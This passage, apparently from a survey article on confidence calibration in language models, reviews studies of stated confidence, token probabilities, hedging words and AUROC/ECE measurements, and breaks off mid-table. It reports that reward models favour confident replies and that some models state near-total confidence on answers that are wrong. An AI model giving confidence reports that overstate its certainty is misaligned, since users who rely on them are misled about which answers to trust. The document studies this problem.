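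Stated confidence was not affected in the same way. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked preference-trained models for a probability and compared it with agreement among ten sampled answers. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 from the sampled answers and 0.068 from the stated probabilities. The area under its accuracy-coverage curve, where higher is better, hardly differed (0.869 against 0.879). On science questions, asking for four guesses with a probability for each gave an ECE of 0.065 instead of 0.256, and again the area barely changed. So for ChatGPT, the choice between sampled agreement and stated probability mostly affected the overall level of confidence. Claude 1's stated probabilities also had the lower ECE on trivia, but their area was clearly lower (0.839 against 0.915).

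Preference training seems to raise confidence partly because the people who choose between replies reject hedged ones slightly more often. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined several public collections of these choices and found hedges in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters had no special liking for certainty. A reward model trained on these collections favored plain statements much more strongly. For answers about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

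Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a similar test with numerical confidence scores. They added a score between 7 and 10 to one copy of a reply and a score between 0 and 3 to another, then checked which copy the reward models rated higher. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the reply was one that people had rejected.

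A simplified formula shows where this can lead. Suppose the reward for a reply is

reward = *q* + *bc*

where *q* is the quality of the answer, *c* is the stated confidence and *b* is a positive constant. Whatever the value of *q*, the reward is highest when *c* is at the top of the scale. A chatbot that maximised this reward would therefore state full confidence in every answer, right or wrong, and its confidence would have no order at all.

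Real training is less extreme, but Leng and colleagues found a shift in this direction. In two pairs of models tested on common-sense questions, confidence scores were spread across the scale without preference training and clustered near the top with it. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves, ordinary preference training generally raised accuracy, but it also raised ECE and lowered AUROC. A change in the overall level of confidence alone would not have affected AUROC, so the ordering had also become worse.

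*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and reports that base models are well calibrated even at a billion parameters or fewer, but that post-training can break this calibration. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey, adds that pretraining can also affect the confidence a model states. Some numbers are far more common than others in pretraining text, so a model may favour certain percentages for reasons unrelated to how sure it is.

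Dai and Wang found signs of such number habits in current models. When they asked GPT-5.2 for a confidence score between 3 and 38, 58% of its scores were multiples of five, although only seven of the 36 allowed values are. Another 9% or so fell well outside the range. These results don't show how much of GPT-5.2's usual preference for 95 comes from pretraining and how much from human preferences. To separate the two, a researcher would need to compare the model before and after preference training, but the comparisons described here all use older or smaller models.

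### Instructions

An instruction can change the hedging level without any training. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts. At most 5% of answers to the plain prompt contained a hedge or emphatic phrase, compared with 65% when the prompt included an instruction to express certainty or uncertainty. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so a reader who saw only the plain answers could tell almost nothing about which ones the models might have hedged.

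Companies can also build instructions into training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes how the trained model sometimes refused harmless requests or was "excessively hedging". As part of its remedy, OpenAI used a second model to grade replies against a written rubric, for example on whether a refusal was in the desired style or was evasive and rambling. It then made the grade part of the reward. A written policy about tone can therefore affect a model's hedging even when the prompt contains no instruction about tone.

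Newer models can hedge a great deal when the task invites it. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 150 human essays with 75 essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. It distinguishes markers that tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does neither, such as a general remark about how complex an issue is. The models used performed hesitancy at twice the human rate. However, their prompt told them to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human essays, all published before ChatGPT's release, were written without that instruction, so the comparison can't separate the models' own tendencies from the effect of the prompt. It does show that a high level of hedging may reveal little about particular claims, since a remark about complexity applies equally to every claim near it.

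On short factual questions, chatbots can have the opposite fault and include too few caveats. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed their answers to 22 of them. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several models gave a single answer to questions whose rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, leaving out caveats needed for accuracy. Those caveats concern where a rule applies, which isn't quite the same as how sure the model is, but their absence is a reason to doubt that a chatbot hedges at the same level on every task.

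### The wording of the question

Even when the answer is fixed, its measured confidence depends on the text around it. Kim and Kang tested this with five open-weight models and four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings. Each model answered every question once and stated the probability that its answer was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the marking fixed, and measured the token probability of the same answer after different prompts. For an answer of *k* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the score was

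token score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

so that long answers didn't score lower merely for being long.

The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The average ECE was almost the same (0.309 and 0.308), but the token scores were too low in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and too high in all 20 with the original prompt.

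The order of the answers changed as well, as the AUROC of the token score shows:

| Text before the fixed answer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| The question and a request for a short answer only | 0.721 |
| The question and a request for a best guess and its probability | 0.757 |

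Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in every row, so it ranked the answers better than the token scores in the first two rows and worse than those in the last two. Between the first row and the last, the AUROC gap between the two signals changed by an average of 0.189, compared with an average gap of 0.145 in the first row. The ECE gap changed by 0.287, compared with 0.304 in the first row. The better signal changed in eight of the 20 settings on ECE and in eight on AUROC, counting only cases where the 95% intervals show a clear winner both times. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion about which signal to trust from the same answers.

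Most of the change comes from asking for a short answer. This is probably because a chatbot would often begin its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so the low probability of a two-word answer reflects its format as much as any doubt about the fact. Once the prompt asks for a short answer, also asking for confidence moves the gap by only 0.050 in AUROC, and the better signal never clearly changes. In multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter, the AUROC shift averages 0.043 and the better signal never changes. The ordering from token probabilities is therefore less arbitrary than the headline figures suggest, provided the researcher reads the probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer. Measuring the level requires the same care, because a correction that Kim and Kang fitted after one prompt did not work after the other.

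Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They gave 11 models ten wordings of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much the confidence in an unchanged answer varied:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across wordings

On science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99, meaning it typically varied by about one percentage point. Token probability scored 0.94. But all ten wordings required a short answer with no explanation, so they did not test the change that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment. The two studies are compatible if small rewordings have little effect and changing the kind of answer requested has a large one. The format of the confidence request also matters, since Ghosh and colleagues found that three formats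 produced rankings of the questions that barely agreed.

Stated confidence hardly changed with the prompt, but this robustness isn't necessarily a sign of quality, because a model that always gave 95% would get a perfect score. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and compared differences in confidence between groups with differences within groups. On science questions, stated confidence hardly changed with the answer's meaning either. It differed between groups by only 0.03 more than within them, compared with 0.17 for token probability.

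Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied the answers themselves. Stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. Replacing an accepted variant of a correct answer with the standard form had a larger effect, raising stated confidence by 0.114 on trivia questions.

### How a high level destroys the order

High confidence harms the ordering when it creates ties, which are likely because the scale has a fixed maximum. If training or prompting pushes every score up, answers that scored 70, 80 and 90 can all end up at 100.

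The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of correct claims that have the top score and *w* the share of incorrect claims that do. An incorrect claim at the top ties with the correct claims there and outranks all the others, so even if every remaining pair is in the right order,

AUROC ≤ (1 − *w*) + *rw*/2

If all the correct claims and 90% of the incorrect ones have the top confidence score, AUROC can't exceed 0.55, however much information the model has about its errors.

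Small models' stated confidence can saturate near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models from four families 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Ratings of 95, 98 and 100 can still partly rank answers, but a system that withheld every answer rated below 95 would withhold very few.

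The information seems to get lost when the model states its confidence as a number. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' ratings for each question, the average correlated with the question's difficulty at 0.50, so the occasional lower ratings tended to fall on the harder questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes of the models' internal activations reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

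Changing how models are asked for their confidence doesn't reliably help. When Cacioli used ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", few ratings reached the top of the scale, but the prompt disrupted the task, and five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Dai and Wang changed the scale from 0–100 to 60–100. The range covered by the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's scores shrank from about 12 points to about three, because the model stayed near the top instead of spreading its scores over the new scale.

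It is less clear how much of the confidence ordering remains in frontier models. Dai and Wang report AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 for their six main models, which would mean that a few round numbers still separate right from wrong answers fairly well. But their figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are hard to reconcile. The model gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. If all the questions are pooled, these numbers imply that about 65% of its errors had the top score, which limits AUROC to about 0.57, well below the reported 0.79. All of these figures are averages over three benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

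### What the level still indicates

Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the level of hedging is not purely an artifact of training and prompting, because a hedge can be informative even without comparison to the model's other hedges. Across their nine models, answers with emphatic phrases were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time, on questions where guessing would give 25%. Readers would have been about right to take "I'm not sure" to mean that the model was close to guessing, though they would have been badly misled if they took "I'm certain" literally.

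This asymmetry makes sense if preference training discourages hedging, because the remaining hedges would tend to mark the strongest doubts. It probably wouldn't hold for a model instructed to soften everything. Some of the 21-point difference may also come from pooling the models. Two of the smaller ones hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases. If they were also less accurate, hedged answers would look worse in the pooled data even if no model hedged more on the answers it got wrong.

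The average level is a poorer guide to how well a model does on a whole set of questions. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.15 on science questions but 0.61 on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects. An error that large means the models kept stating high confidence while most of their answers were wrong. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4's stated probabilities had an ECE of only 0.024 on trivia, so a user could have taken them almost at face value. The same way of asking gave an ECE of 0.350 on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions.

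## Whether hedging words keep a consistent order

If a model reliably writes "probably" when it is more confident and "possibly" when it is less confident, its hedges give a usable ranking of its confidence, even if people would understand both words differently. Three large studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences holds fairly well across tasks, but that the order among the hedges is much less stable.

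### The agreement behind each hedge

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets whose tasks include recalling obscure facts, answering science exam questions and spotting false statements. They told each model to answer briefly and convey its uncertainty with at most one hedge per sentence. Another model then picked out the hedges and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with two hedges and hedges that appeared fewer than ten times, and treated unhedged sentences as a separate group.

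For each hedge they calculated its *marker internal confidence* (MIC), the average sampling agreement of the sentences that contain it:

MIC = (1/*S*) Σ conf(*s*)

Here *S* is the number of sentences with that hedge in one task, and conf(*s*) is the agreement between sentence *s* and 20 fresh answers to the same question. If a model wrote "likely" in three sentences with agreement scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, its MIC for "likely" would be 0.63.

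MIC measures how much a sentence agrees with the model's own samples, not whether it is true. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, but all 20 fresh answers agreed with that sentence, giving it a score of 1. If the birthplace is wrong, the hedge was a better guide to the truth than the score.

Liu and Cohan give the MIC of six hedges for Qwen3-32B on 11 tasks, four of which are shown here. PopQA and SimpleQA contain questions about hard or obscure facts. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given response contains a false claim. SciQ consists of science exam questions.

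| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

For this model, "probably" has a higher MIC than "possibly" in these four tasks and in the other seven. The values vary by task, and "possibly" on SciQ (0.86) marks far more agreement than "probably" on PopQA (0.66). The order of the words in between is less consistent. The six hedges rank similarly on PopQA and SciQ, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, but the correlation between PopQA and SimpleQA is only 0.09, and "might" moves from fifth place to first. All six lie within 0.11 of each other on SimpleQA, so small differences are enough to change their order.

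### How much of the order comes from unhedged sentences

Three of Liu and Cohan's measures of each model's consistency matter most here. The within-task error is the average absolute gap between a hedge's MIC on one set of questions and the agreement score of each new sentence that contains the hedge, using other questions from the same task. The cross-task error is the same gap when the MIC comes from one task and the new sentences from another. For the third measure, they rank the hedges that two tasks share by MIC in each task and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They average the correlation over all pairs of tasks, first with the unhedged sentences ranked as one more item and then without them.

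| Model | Within-task error | Cross-task error | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Rank correlation without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
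| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

On average, the error rises from 0.12 within a task to 0.20 across tasks. A hedge can have a low error without being informative. If nearly all of a model's sentences have agreement scores around 0.9, any word will predict 0.9 with little error. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors in the table but also the lowest rank correlation when unhedged sentences are included.

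The order of hedging words looks much less consistent when unhedged sentences are excluded. With those sentences included, 11 of the 13 models have a rank correlation of 0.68 or more, and the median is 0.77. Without them, the median falls to 0.39. The correlation falls for every model except Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

A single item with a fixed place can produce a good deal of correlation. Suppose two tasks share *n* items, unhedged sentences rank first in both, and the hedges below them fall in random order. The expected rank correlation is then

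3 / (*n* + 1)

which is 0.5 for five items and 0.27 for ten. A model with no consistent order among its hedges can therefore still look fairly orderly, especially if its tasks have few hedges in common.

For most of these models, then, a reader who has learned a model's habits on one task can rely on the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences on another, but shouldn't expect much from the differences among hedges. Even the first difference needs checking for each model, because on SciQ, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an MIC of 0.74, lower than its sentences with "most likely" (0.81) or "often" (0.89). "Often" is a doubtful example of a hedge, since in a sentence such as "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae" it describes how frequently something happens, not doubt about the claim.

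Some of the disorder may be noise. The hedges lie close together, with a standard deviation within each task of only 8% to 29% of their mean, so small errors in MIC can change their order. Liu and Cohan repeated the analysis for five models using only hedges that appeared at least 100 times, and the rank correlations barely changed. But they kept the unhedged sentences in, so this check doesn't rule out rare hedges as a cause of the weak order among the hedges themselves. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models in the prompt that they had high "metacognitive sensitivity" and excellent self-awareness, the hedges moved even closer together (for Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%).

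### Hedges and correct answers

A person deciding what to check cares more about whether an answer is true than whether samples agree. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) scored each hedge by the share of answers containing it that were correct. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions and was right in 20 of them, a score of 64.5% for that model and task.

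The experiments covered seven models and seven datasets, including mathematics, medicine and law, all with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Each phrase's accuracy on a dataset's training questions was used as the confidence for new answers containing that phrase. If answers with "fairly certain" had been right 64.5% of the time, every new answer with that phrase got a confidence of 64.5%. For comparison, the models also stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

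| Source of confidence | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Hedges, scored on the same dataset | 8.2% |
| Hedges, scored on a different dataset | 17.7% |
| Stated number | 16.6% |

The first row shows that a hedge's accuracy is fairly predictable within one kind of question. It doesn't show that hedges predict accuracy better than stated numbers do, because Liu, Zong and colleagues used thousands of marked answers to convert the hedges into accuracies but took the numbers at face value. Converting the numbers in the same way would probably have reduced their error too. Even without this conversion, GPT-4o's numbers had a slightly lower error than its hedges (7.6% against 8.6%).

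Moving to another dataset more than doubles the error of the hedges. Much of this increase comes from differences in question difficulty. Across datasets, the accuracy of a given hedge had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy, so answers marked "probably" tend to be right more often on datasets where the model does better overall. Mixing subjects within a single dataset also raises the error, which averaged 16.0% within MMLU, a dataset of many subjects, but 6.3% within medical questions.

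The order of the hedges also varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21. The best of the seven models, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. Both are far below the 0.68 or more that most models reached in Liu and Cohan's main analysis. The gap has at least three likely explanations.

Both studies count the lack of a hedge as a marker, but the 2025 study's prompt required exactly one hedge in every answer. This probably left few unhedged answers to stabilize the ranking. If so, the fairer comparison is with Liu and Cohan's results excluding unhedged sentences, where the median is 0.39.

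Accuracy is also a noisier measure than agreement. Each answer is either right or wrong, so if 75% are right, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.43. In Liu and Cohan's data, the agreement scores of Qwen3-32B's sentences with "likely" on PopQA had a standard deviation of 0.17. Estimating a hedge's accuracy as precisely as its average agreement would therefore take about six times as many answers. Liu, Zong and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 23 percentage points for a hedge that appears ten times, their minimum, and about ten points for one that appears 50 times. When they raised the minimum to 100, the average rank correlation stayed at 0.21. Rare hedges alone are therefore less likely to explain the weak correlation, but the remaining hedges were also closer together in accuracy and so easier to reorder by chance.

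The third reason is that the studies average their correlations differently. Liu and Cohan use a transformation that gives extra weight to correlations near 1, while the 2025 study takes a plain average, which is usually lower. The models differ too. In the 2025 study, more accurate models tended to have more consistent rankings, with a correlation of 0.75 across the seven models. The newer Gemini models in Liu and Cohan's table don't fit that pattern.

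Liu, Zong and colleagues also fault the models for rarely using hedges that mark very low confidence. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. This criticism seems misplaced for questions with fixed options. A model that gives "yes" less than a 10% chance of being right should answer "no", and with five options its best guess should have at least a 20% chance. Very low confidence makes more sense for open questions, where every answer a model can think of may be unlikely to be right.

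### Hedging words compared with numbers and token probabilities

Hedging can still separate right answers from wrong ones within a single test, even when the order among hedging words is weak. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared three confidence signals from 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All three came from the same reply, to a prompt that asked for a short explanation with hedges where the model was uncertain, then an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

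Tao and colleagues only had to rescale the stated number. For the token score, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the reply, so a long explanation could affect the score much more than the one-letter answer. To score the words, they removed the stated number and gave the question and the rest of the reply to a judge, Llama 4 Maverick, which rated how certain the reply sounded from 0 to 1. Their instructions gave four worked examples, including an answer that began "I think" (0.8), one that named two possible episodes of a television series (0.5), and "I don't know" (0).

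Tao and colleagues compare a judge's score of the words in an answer with other signals, including stated confidence and the token score. They report that, averaged over the models, the judge's score beats the next-best signal by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. The results for individual models are more mixed.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: words | AUROC: number | AUROC: tokens | ECE: words | ECE: number | ECE: tokens |
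|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.263 | 0.760 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.341 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.356 | 0.663 | 0.579 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.218 | 0.228 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.074 |
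| Grok 3 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.164 |

Hedging words had a much higher AUROC than stated numbers in the two weakest models, but almost no advantage in the others. Among the models that answered at least three quarters of the questions correctly, sometimes the words scored higher and sometimes the numbers did, usually by less than 0.04.

Tao and colleagues examined why the weak models scored surprisingly well and found that these models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to give such replies low confidence, and many were wrong, so the high AUROC came partly from how the judge rated bad replies and not from the models' choice of words. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have detected mistakes in the explanations, since it got 79% of the questions right and Qwen3-0.6B only 25%. Tao and colleagues didn't test for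 this, but showing the judge only the hedges would have avoided the problem.

A comparison with sampling agreement supports the same conclusion. With ten extra answers per question, sampling agreement had an AUROC of 0.628 for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.763 for the hedging words. For Qwen3-32B outside reasoning mode, sampling agreement had the higher AUROC, at 0.817 compared with 0.705. In the larger model, where the judge's score is more likely to reflect actual hedging, the words seem to convey only part of the information in repeated answers.

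### Reading hedges by the model's own usage

A judge gives "very likely" a high score because people do, whether or not the model being judged uses the phrase that way. Tao and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick on invented sentences such as "Gary believes it is somewhat likely that their boss owns a blue car", and its scores rose with the strength of the phrase. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) refines the method by averaging several judges and showing them people's ratings of hedges. This should reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it ties the scores even more closely to human usage.

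Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people and models use phrases that express confidence. They built a table of 115 phrases from psychology studies, giving each an average confidence score based on people's ratings. They then gave models a list of such phrases to use and fitted a new score for each phrase to best predict which answers were correct. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.41 with the human scores, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted scores.

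On science questions, GPT-4o's fitted scores put several phrases in an order that would surprise most readers:

| Phrase | Fitted score for GPT-4o | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The fitted scores that Duan and colleagues call probabilities look more like positions in a ranking of 32 phrases, because every score they list is a multiple of 1/31 when rounded. On that reading, "likely" is the lowest-ranked phrase. If the scores were probabilities, answers marked "likely" would never have been right. The order may also be partly noise. In one test, increasing the number of training answers from 100 to 500 raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60, which suggests that scores fitted to a few hundred answers could still change with more data.

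The fitted scores carry over between models to some extent. When Duan and colleagues fitted scores to one model's answers to science questions and applied them to another's, AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72. However, this test used a single dataset, and the other studies find that problems arise when the questions change.

It may seem odd that words reach AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78 in Tao and colleagues' test if the order among hedges is as weak as the other two studies suggest. But an AUROC of that size doesn't require any order among the hedges. Suppose a model leaves 90% of its correct answers unhedged but only 50% of its incorrect ones, and picks its hedges at random for the rest. A comparison of hedged with unhedged answers then gives an AUROC of

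(0.9 × 0.5) + ½(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.70

where the second term is the half credit for ties. To find out whether "probably" and "possibly" add anything to this, a researcher would have to compute AUROC among the hedged answers alone, and none of the three studies reports that figure.

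## How well models rank their answers by rating and by comparison

A model's choice of hedge gives little information about which answer is more likely to be correct, so a finer ranking needs another signal. A researcher can rate each answer alone, either by asking the model for a confidence score or by checking how much repeated answers agree. The researcher can also show the model two of its answers and ask which one it is surer of.

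When recent models state one confidence rating per answer, the ratings usually give an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. A second sample raises AUROC by several points in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Comparing answers clearly worked better than rating each one once in tests on models from 2023 and 2024, but its advantage over repeated rating depends on the metric, and there is little evidence about current models.

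### One number per answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each from MMLU and requested a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | AUROC on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.793 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.777 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.767 |
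| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.498 |

GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, ranked its answers far better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models' overall AUROCs were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between two random halves of the questions. Averaged over all models, AUROC was highest on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest on formal reasoning (0.655). But each model's pattern of strong and weak subjects barely repeated from one half to the other.

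AUROC can rise between two generations of a model for different reasons. It rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and from 0.565 to 0.771 between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at the questions that each older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly, and its confidence on the rest was about eight points lower than Opus 4.1's. Gemma 4 answered 83% of them correctly, but its confidence on the rest fell by less than three points, and its new mistakes had an average confidence of 91. Opus had become better at assigning lower confidence to its errors. Gemma mostly made fewer errors, and its confidence will probably give users little warning of those that remain.

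An earlier version of the same study gave GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.530. The software had filled in a score of 50 whenever it couldn't find one in the reply, which happened on 980 of 1,500 questions. Without those default scores, the AUROC is 0.800.

The same models get quite different results on other tasks. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a mix of three mathematics benchmarks. On the 108 medical questions in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, GPT-5 reached 0.919 and GPT-5 nano 0.644, though GPT-5 made only six errors. Results vary even more on tasks for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own progress at several stages, and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93.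 The models' confidence was less informative when they judged whether the latest step had changed anything than when they judged how far they had progressed.

Even two tests on the same kind of question can disagree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model on 99 audited questions from the TriviaQA set. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, got only 0.703 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 questions from the same set. The smaller test contains few errors (nine for DeepSeek), so chance may explain some of the gap. Marking may explain more. Suppose a share *m* of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the model is as confident in them as in its other right answers. Then

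measured AUROC = (1 − *m*) × true AUROC + *m*/2.

If half of the answers marked wrong are right but in an unexpected form, a true AUROC of 0.94 will be measured as 0.72. Strict matching against a list of accepted answers can mismark a share that large when a model is right most of the time.

Results from two newer models show that much can depend on the spread of the scores. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol on question-answering tasks for AI agents and grouped the answers by stated confidence.

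| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: correct | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 80% | 0 | – |
| 80–89 | 20 | 65% | 0 | – |
| 90–100 | 97 | 95% | 123 | 83% |

If all scores within a range count as tied, the AUROC calculated from these numbers is about 0.72 for Fable 5 and exactly 0.5 for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol's exact scores between 90 and 100 might still separate some of its right and wrong answers, but a reader who saw only "over 90%" couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right. For Fable 5, the useful distinction is between scores above and below 90. When the test buried the evidence the models needed, Fable 5's AUROC by the same calculation was 0.70, and GPT-5.6-sol gave a few scores below 90.

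Some studies of frontier models don't report AUROC, but readers can still infer something about the ordering from their figures. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and reported Brier scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a human volunteer scored nearly the same, 0.103 and 0.105, but Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. The uncertainty terms of their Brier scores are therefore 0.143 and 0.208. The reliability term can't be negative, so resolution must be at least the uncertainty minus the Brier score, which is 0.040 for Gemini and 0.103 for the volunteer.

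The ranking therefore depended much more on the volunteer's confidence. Part of the ranking was easy, because a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The volunteer got 28% of these right, about what guessing would give, and could improve the ranking by recognising these answers as guesses.

### What more samples add

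Sampling agreement needs at least two answers to the same question, and stated confidence can also benefit from averaging. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured both on 17 tasks with three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. For each question they took the most common answer among *K* samples as the model's answer. Agreement was the share of samples that gave this answer, and stated confidence was the average of the numbers attached to it. They also combined the two:

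combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence.

The mathematics group contains school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition problems (AIME) and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. The science group contains seven MMLU-Pro subjects, from biology to engineering, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The humanities group covers law, history, psychology and similar subjects from MMLU-Pro. The table gives the average AUROC.

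| Tasks | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
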